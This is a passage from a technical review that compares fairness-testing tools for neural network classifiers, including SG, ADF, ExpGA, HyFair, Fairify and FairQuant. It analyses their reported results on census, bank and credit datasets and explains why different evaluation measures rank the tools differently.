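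Using the gradient to choose people worked better than SG's method when Zhang and colleagues tested each phase separately. Starting from the same 1,000 records of the Adult data, with sex protected, ADF's global phase found 334 cases and SG's found 54. In the local phase, ADF found 32% more on average when both tools started from the same known cases. The overall success rate also depends on how each tool divides its time between the two phases, which may be why this advantage disappears in the table.

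*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* compared ExpGA, the genetic search, with both tools in 2022. Each had one hour on networks with five layers of 128 neurons, and the results are averages over 30 runs:

| Data and protected attribute | SG: cases | ADF: cases | ExpGA: cases | SG: success rate | ADF: success rate | ExpGA: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 1,530 | 21,795 | 29,467 | 36.5% | 54.3% | 67.8% |
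| Adult, race | 588 | 8,097 | 30,171 | 13.5% | 17.1% | 33.4% |
| Adult, sex | 871 | 24,974 | 141,049 | 12.3% | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 2,592 | 11,852 | 27,099 | 68.6% | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| German Credit, age | 4,659 | 5,957 | 34,048 | 60.5% | 27.5% | 73.4% |
| German Credit, sex | 1,321 | 8,052 | 65,009 | 17.5% | 12.9% | 23.1% |

SG took 0.8 to 6.1 seconds per case, ADF 0.14 to 0.60 and ExpGA 0.03 to 0.13. SG again had a respectable success rate, beating ADF in three rows and ranking highest on Bank Marketing, although ExpGA overtook it there when the run lasted two hours. When random exploration from the same starting people replaced ExpGA's genetic algorithm, the success rate never exceeded 6% and each case took six times as long.

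These figures are now old, and they are weaker evidence about solvers than they seem. SG's original code wasn't public, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote it from the published description, and the ExpGA experiments used a version of SG from ADF's repository. Both comparisons therefore depend on code from a competing team.

SG's time also includes fitting the explanations, and neither paper reports how much of it the solver took. The path conditions of a small tree are simple limits on a few attributes, which a solver can usually handle in milliseconds. Each explanation requires running the model on many nearby inputs, so the explanations may well have taken most of the time. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022) lists SG among the search-based methods, which seems accurate to me because the solver only generates the next input to test.

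### HyFair: a solver first, then a search

HyFair, the tool by Akash and colleagues, gives the solver a larger part. It uses a MILP solver on the network itself to find a first pair, then looks for the person whose scores vary most across protected groups. The search works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random record from the data and have the solver find a pair whose scores differ by more than 0.05.
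2. Run the network on that person with every combination of protected values, and count how many groups the scores fall into.
3. Propose another person, count the groups again, and decide whether to move there.
4. Whenever the current person doesn't beat the best one so far, call the solver for a new starting point.

The paper suggests forming the groups by cutting the range of scores into equal bins. Bins of 0.05 between 0 and 1 allow at most 20 groups. If a person's scores fall into $k$ bins, at least $k-2$ whole bins lie between the lowest and the highest score, so the scores span at least

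$$0.05\,(k-2).$$

Akash and colleagues first compared the solver stage with Fairify on 20 of Fairify's 25 networks. These are some of the averages over repeated runs:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify: pairs | Fairify: first pair after | HyFair: pairs | HyFair: first pair after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 24 | 1.4 | 81.5 s | 23.2 | 0.5 s |
| AC4 | 200 | 0.4 | 71.2 s | 0.4 | 106.2 s |
| AC6 | 24 | 0.4 | 139.1 s | 25.0 | 0.3 s |
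| AC12 | 45 | 0 | – | 13.2 | 3.8 s |
| BM3 | 100 | 4.4 | 22.3 s | 58.8 | 2.3 s |
| BM4 | 300 | 0.6 | 6.5 s | 0 | – |
| BM7 | 128 | 8.4 | 24.1 s | 0 | – |
| BM8 | 124 | 0 | – | 1.6 | 63.7 s |

HyFair found more pairs than Fairify in 17 of the 20 networks and the same number in AC4. HyFair looks for a difference in scores and Fairify for a changed decision, so the two columns measure slightly different things. This hardly matters on AC1, where the first person HyFair found had scores in 17.6 groups on average, which span at least 0.78 by the formula above. A span that wide has to cross 0.5, so the decision changes too.

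The experiment doesn't isolate the difference between MILP and SMT because, as Akash and colleagues note, Fairify spends much of its time dividing the domain and deleting neurons before it solves anything. They also found that Z3 tends to return pairs close to each other, while the MILP solver returns pairs from different regions, often near the edge between a fair region and an unfair one. Fairify's count for AC1 also varies between experiments, from eight in Biswas and Rajan's half-hour run with race protected to three when Kim and colleagues ran it with sex protected.

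### Annealing and the random walk

For the second stage, Akash and colleagues used *simulated annealing*, a search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape from a dead end. A candidate with at least as many groups as the current person is always acceptable. One with $d$ fewer groups is accepted with probability

$$e^{-d/T},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=3$, the search accepts a loss of three groups 37% of the time, and at $T=1$ only 5% of the time. Annealing normally starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

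The baseline was a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour whether or not it is better. Each method ran for four hours on each of 18 networks. These are some of the results:

| Network | Most groups: random walk | Most groups: annealing | Time to reach it: random walk | Time to reach it: annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 4,561 s | 1,162 s |
| AC6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 338 s | 93 s |
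| AC8 | 16.0 | 16.9 | 1,804 s | 2,569 s |
| AC9 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 102 s | 443 s |
| AC10 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 4,245 s | 3,778 s |
| BM2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 738 s | 936 s |
| BM6 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1,002 s | 137 s |

Akash and colleagues report that annealing found the maximum in 17 of the 18 networks (94%). But it tied with the random walk in 11 of those and led by at most one group in the other six. In six of the ties, both methods reached 20, the most that bins of 0.05 allow, so the measure couldn't have shown a difference. Annealing reached the maximum sooner in six of the 11 ties, and the random walk did in five. Annealing found more discriminatory people in ten networks, all of them census networks, and the random walk found more in the other eight. I'd call this a small advantage for annealing at most.

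The solver probably accounts for much of what both methods find. According to the printed algorithm, both the random walk and annealing call it for a new person after every step that doesn't beat the best result so far. The plain form of annealing also proposes the current person again at least 90% of the time, so most of its steps keep the person the solver has just returned. On AC4, each method completed only about 200 steps in four hours, or more than a minute per step. A baseline without the solver would have shown what the solver contributes.

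The four-hour annealing runs raised the solver stage's maximum from 8.5 groups to 20 on AC4 and from 9 to 20 on AC11. On BM5, annealing reached only six groups, down from nine in the solver stage, and there were smaller drops on AC7, AC8 and AC10. A search that keeps its best result shouldn't end up below its starting point, so the two experiments may have used different settings.

Annealing found an average of 2,245 discriminatory people in AC2, but only about four of them were the most extreme cases, with scores in 19 groups. Someone who wants the worst case rather than any case therefore has a reason to keep searching after finding the first pair.

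### BM4 and BM7: certified fair, with pairs

Akash and colleagues left BM4 and BM7 out of the annealing experiment because, they write, HyFair had certified both as fair. Yet their own table shows that Fairify found pairs in both. So did every other tool that searched these networks for changed decisions:

| Test | Protected attribute | BM4 | BM7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyFair, score difference above 0.05 | at least nine protected values | no pairs | no pairs |
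| Fairify, run by Akash and colleagues | as for HyFair | 0.6 pairs on average | 8.4 pairs on average |
| Fairify, run by Kim and colleagues | age, in two groups | 4 pairs | 57 pairs |
| FairQuant | age, in two groups | 5,135 pairs | 7,017 pairs |
| PyCT | age | a pair after ten hours | a pair after 20 minutes |
| Random tests by Huang and colleagues | age | decision changed in 0% | decision changed in 1.42% |

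The figure "at least nine" is an inference from HyFair's results on other bank networks. HyFair found people who each had scores in nine groups as the protected value changed, which requires at least nine protected values. Kim and colleagues used a version of the data with only two age groups. A change from one age to another in the finer version may have no exact counterpart in theirs, so the queries differ even if age is the protected attribute in both.

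The definition of a violation could also matter, because HyFair does not count a changed decision as a violation if the scores are close enough. BM4 fits this explanation, since the person Fairify found there had scores in exactly two groups, and two neighbouring bins can hold almost equal scores.

That explanation doesn't fit BM7 as easily. The first person Fairify found in BM7 had scores in four groups on average, and those scores span at least 0.10. If the bins, the network and the input ranges were the same in both runs, that person also violates HyFair's definition, and a correct solver couldn't have certified the network.

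The printed constraints require the output of every layer to be at least 0. If this includes the last layer, all negative raw scores become 0. Two people with raw scores of −2 and 0.04 would then appear to differ by 0.04, which is within the tolerance, even though their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.51 and they get different decisions. The code may not follow the printed constraints this closely.

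Time limits could also matter. The MILP solver had 100 seconds per call, and BM4 has more hidden neurons than any other network in the experiment. Finding the first pair took 106 seconds on average in AC4, the next largest network, and 64 seconds in BM8, which is about the size of BM7. If the tool counted runs that timed out without finding a pair as fair, BM4 and BM7 would be likely to be affected. Akash and colleagues describe their certification as "bounded to a time-out, and sensitive to seed selection", whereas a proof for the whole domain wouldn't depend on which record the search started from.

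We can't tell from the published figures which of these differences is responsible. But there is little doubt that BM7's decisions depend on age, because Huang and colleagues found changed decisions in 1.42% of random tests, or about one in 70, without using a solver. The evidence for BM4 is somewhat weaker, since random tests found nothing and PyCT may have tried an age outside the valid range, although FairQuant's pairs come from running the network on people within its ranges. The quickest way to resolve the conflict would be to run both networks on the pairs that Fairify found and compare the decisions and probabilities.

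### GC5 and the choice of protected attribute

GC5, the German Credit network in which FairQuant found pairs after three other tools had failed, looks like an even more striking case. But the tools didn't all protect the same attribute:

| Tool | Protected attribute | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify, original run | sex | 30 minutes | no pair, nothing proved |
| Fairify, run by Kim and colleagues | age | 30 minutes | no pair, nothing certified |
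| PyCT | sex | 60,809 seconds | no pair among 1,443 people |
| PyFair | age and sex | timed out | no pair |
| FairQuant | age | 1.24 seconds | nine pairs, 99.80% of the domain certified |

PyCT's failure doesn't conflict with FairQuant's success, because FairQuant found people whose decision changes with age, while PyCT looked for people whose decision changes with sex. GC5's decisions may never change with sex. Huang and colleagues' random tests also found no case where they do, though that doesn't prove there are none.

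The fair comparison is between FairQuant and Kim and colleagues' run of Fairify, because both had age as the protected attribute and used the same machine. The difference between these two runs is real and very large. PyFair's failure is also a real miss if it used the same network and input ranges, because its query included pairs that differ only in age.

FairQuant drew its random people only from small boxes within the 0.19% of the domain that its bounds had left undecided. A tester who drew uniformly from the whole domain would need about 500 times as many draws to get the same number of people from the undecided part. Even if everyone in that part belonged to a pair, finding one of them would take more than 500 draws on average.

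The draws on GC5 depended on FairQuant's proofs, so GC5 doesn't show that search beats solvers in general. Running FairQuant with sex protected would be more informative than running PyCT for another day, and it might take only seconds, judging by the run on age.

### How the measure picks the winner

AC1 shows how much depends on what one counts. All the tools in this table found discrimination in it:

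| Tool | Protected attribute | Pairs found | Time | Share of the domain certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify, run by Kim and colleagues | sex | 3 | 32 minutes | 0.03% |
| FairQuant | sex | 6,151 | 3.2 seconds | 90.68% |
| PyCT | race | 1, then stopped | 33 seconds | – |
| HyFair, solver stage | several combined | 23.2 on average | 0.5 seconds to the first | – |

FairQuant found by far the most pairs and certified the largest share. HyFair has the shortest reported time to a first pair, and it is the only one of these tools that searched for the person whose scores vary most. Random testing may be a faster way than any of these tools to show that AC1 discriminates. In Huang and colleagues' random tests, changing race changed the decision 2.11% of the time, or about once in every 47 tests. Running that many tests on a network with 24 hidden neurons should take a small fraction of a second.

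Even for retraining, many more pairs may bring only a modest gain, as in the experiment with NeuronFair. Zhang and colleagues retrained their networks on a random 5% of the cases from each tool and measured how often random people were discriminatory cases. On the Adult data with sex protected, the rate fell from 3.14% to 1.90% with SG's cases and to 1.65% with ADF's. Averaged over all six combinations of data and protected attribute, retraining on SG's cases reduced discrimination by 49% and retraining on ADF's reduced it by 57%. This difference is much smaller than the one in the timed runs, where ADF produced 6.5 times as many cases as SG.

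Success rates matter most when an auditor pays for every query. SG looks better on this measure than on any other, finding 686 cases of discrimination per 1,000 tests on Bank Marketing, compared with 579 for ExpGA and 434 for ADF. The ExpGA paper counts only the people whom a tool checks for discrimination, and leaves out the model runs needed to build explanations, which SG does throughout its search. An auditor who also paid for those runs could find SG the most expensive of the three.

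Diversity is harder to measure. The ExpGA paper took 1,000 cases from each tool, compressed all their attributes into two dimensions and plotted them. ExpGA's cases covered the largest area. But such a plot can hide differences lost in the compression, and a tool can cover more area by generating strange people unlike the rest. *Latent Imitator* instead aims for cases that resemble real data, so ranking tools by realism could easily give a different order from ranking them by area.

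Whether a repair worked can also depend on the measure. Akash and colleagues retrained BM5 on discriminatory cases and searched it again. The share of cases in the search that were discriminatory fell from 16.0% to 2.6%, but the largest number of score groups for one person rose from six to nine. On AC8, retraining increased both figures. Adding rules that block decisions for risky combinations of attributes worked better on AC12, where the share fell from 70.8% to 0.3% and the maximum fell from 20 groups to 19.2.

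A pure search can't prove that a network is free of discrimination, and this is the only measure on which it can't score at all. PyFair proved one version of GC4 fair, but ADF could run on that version for any length of time without establishing whether it was fair.
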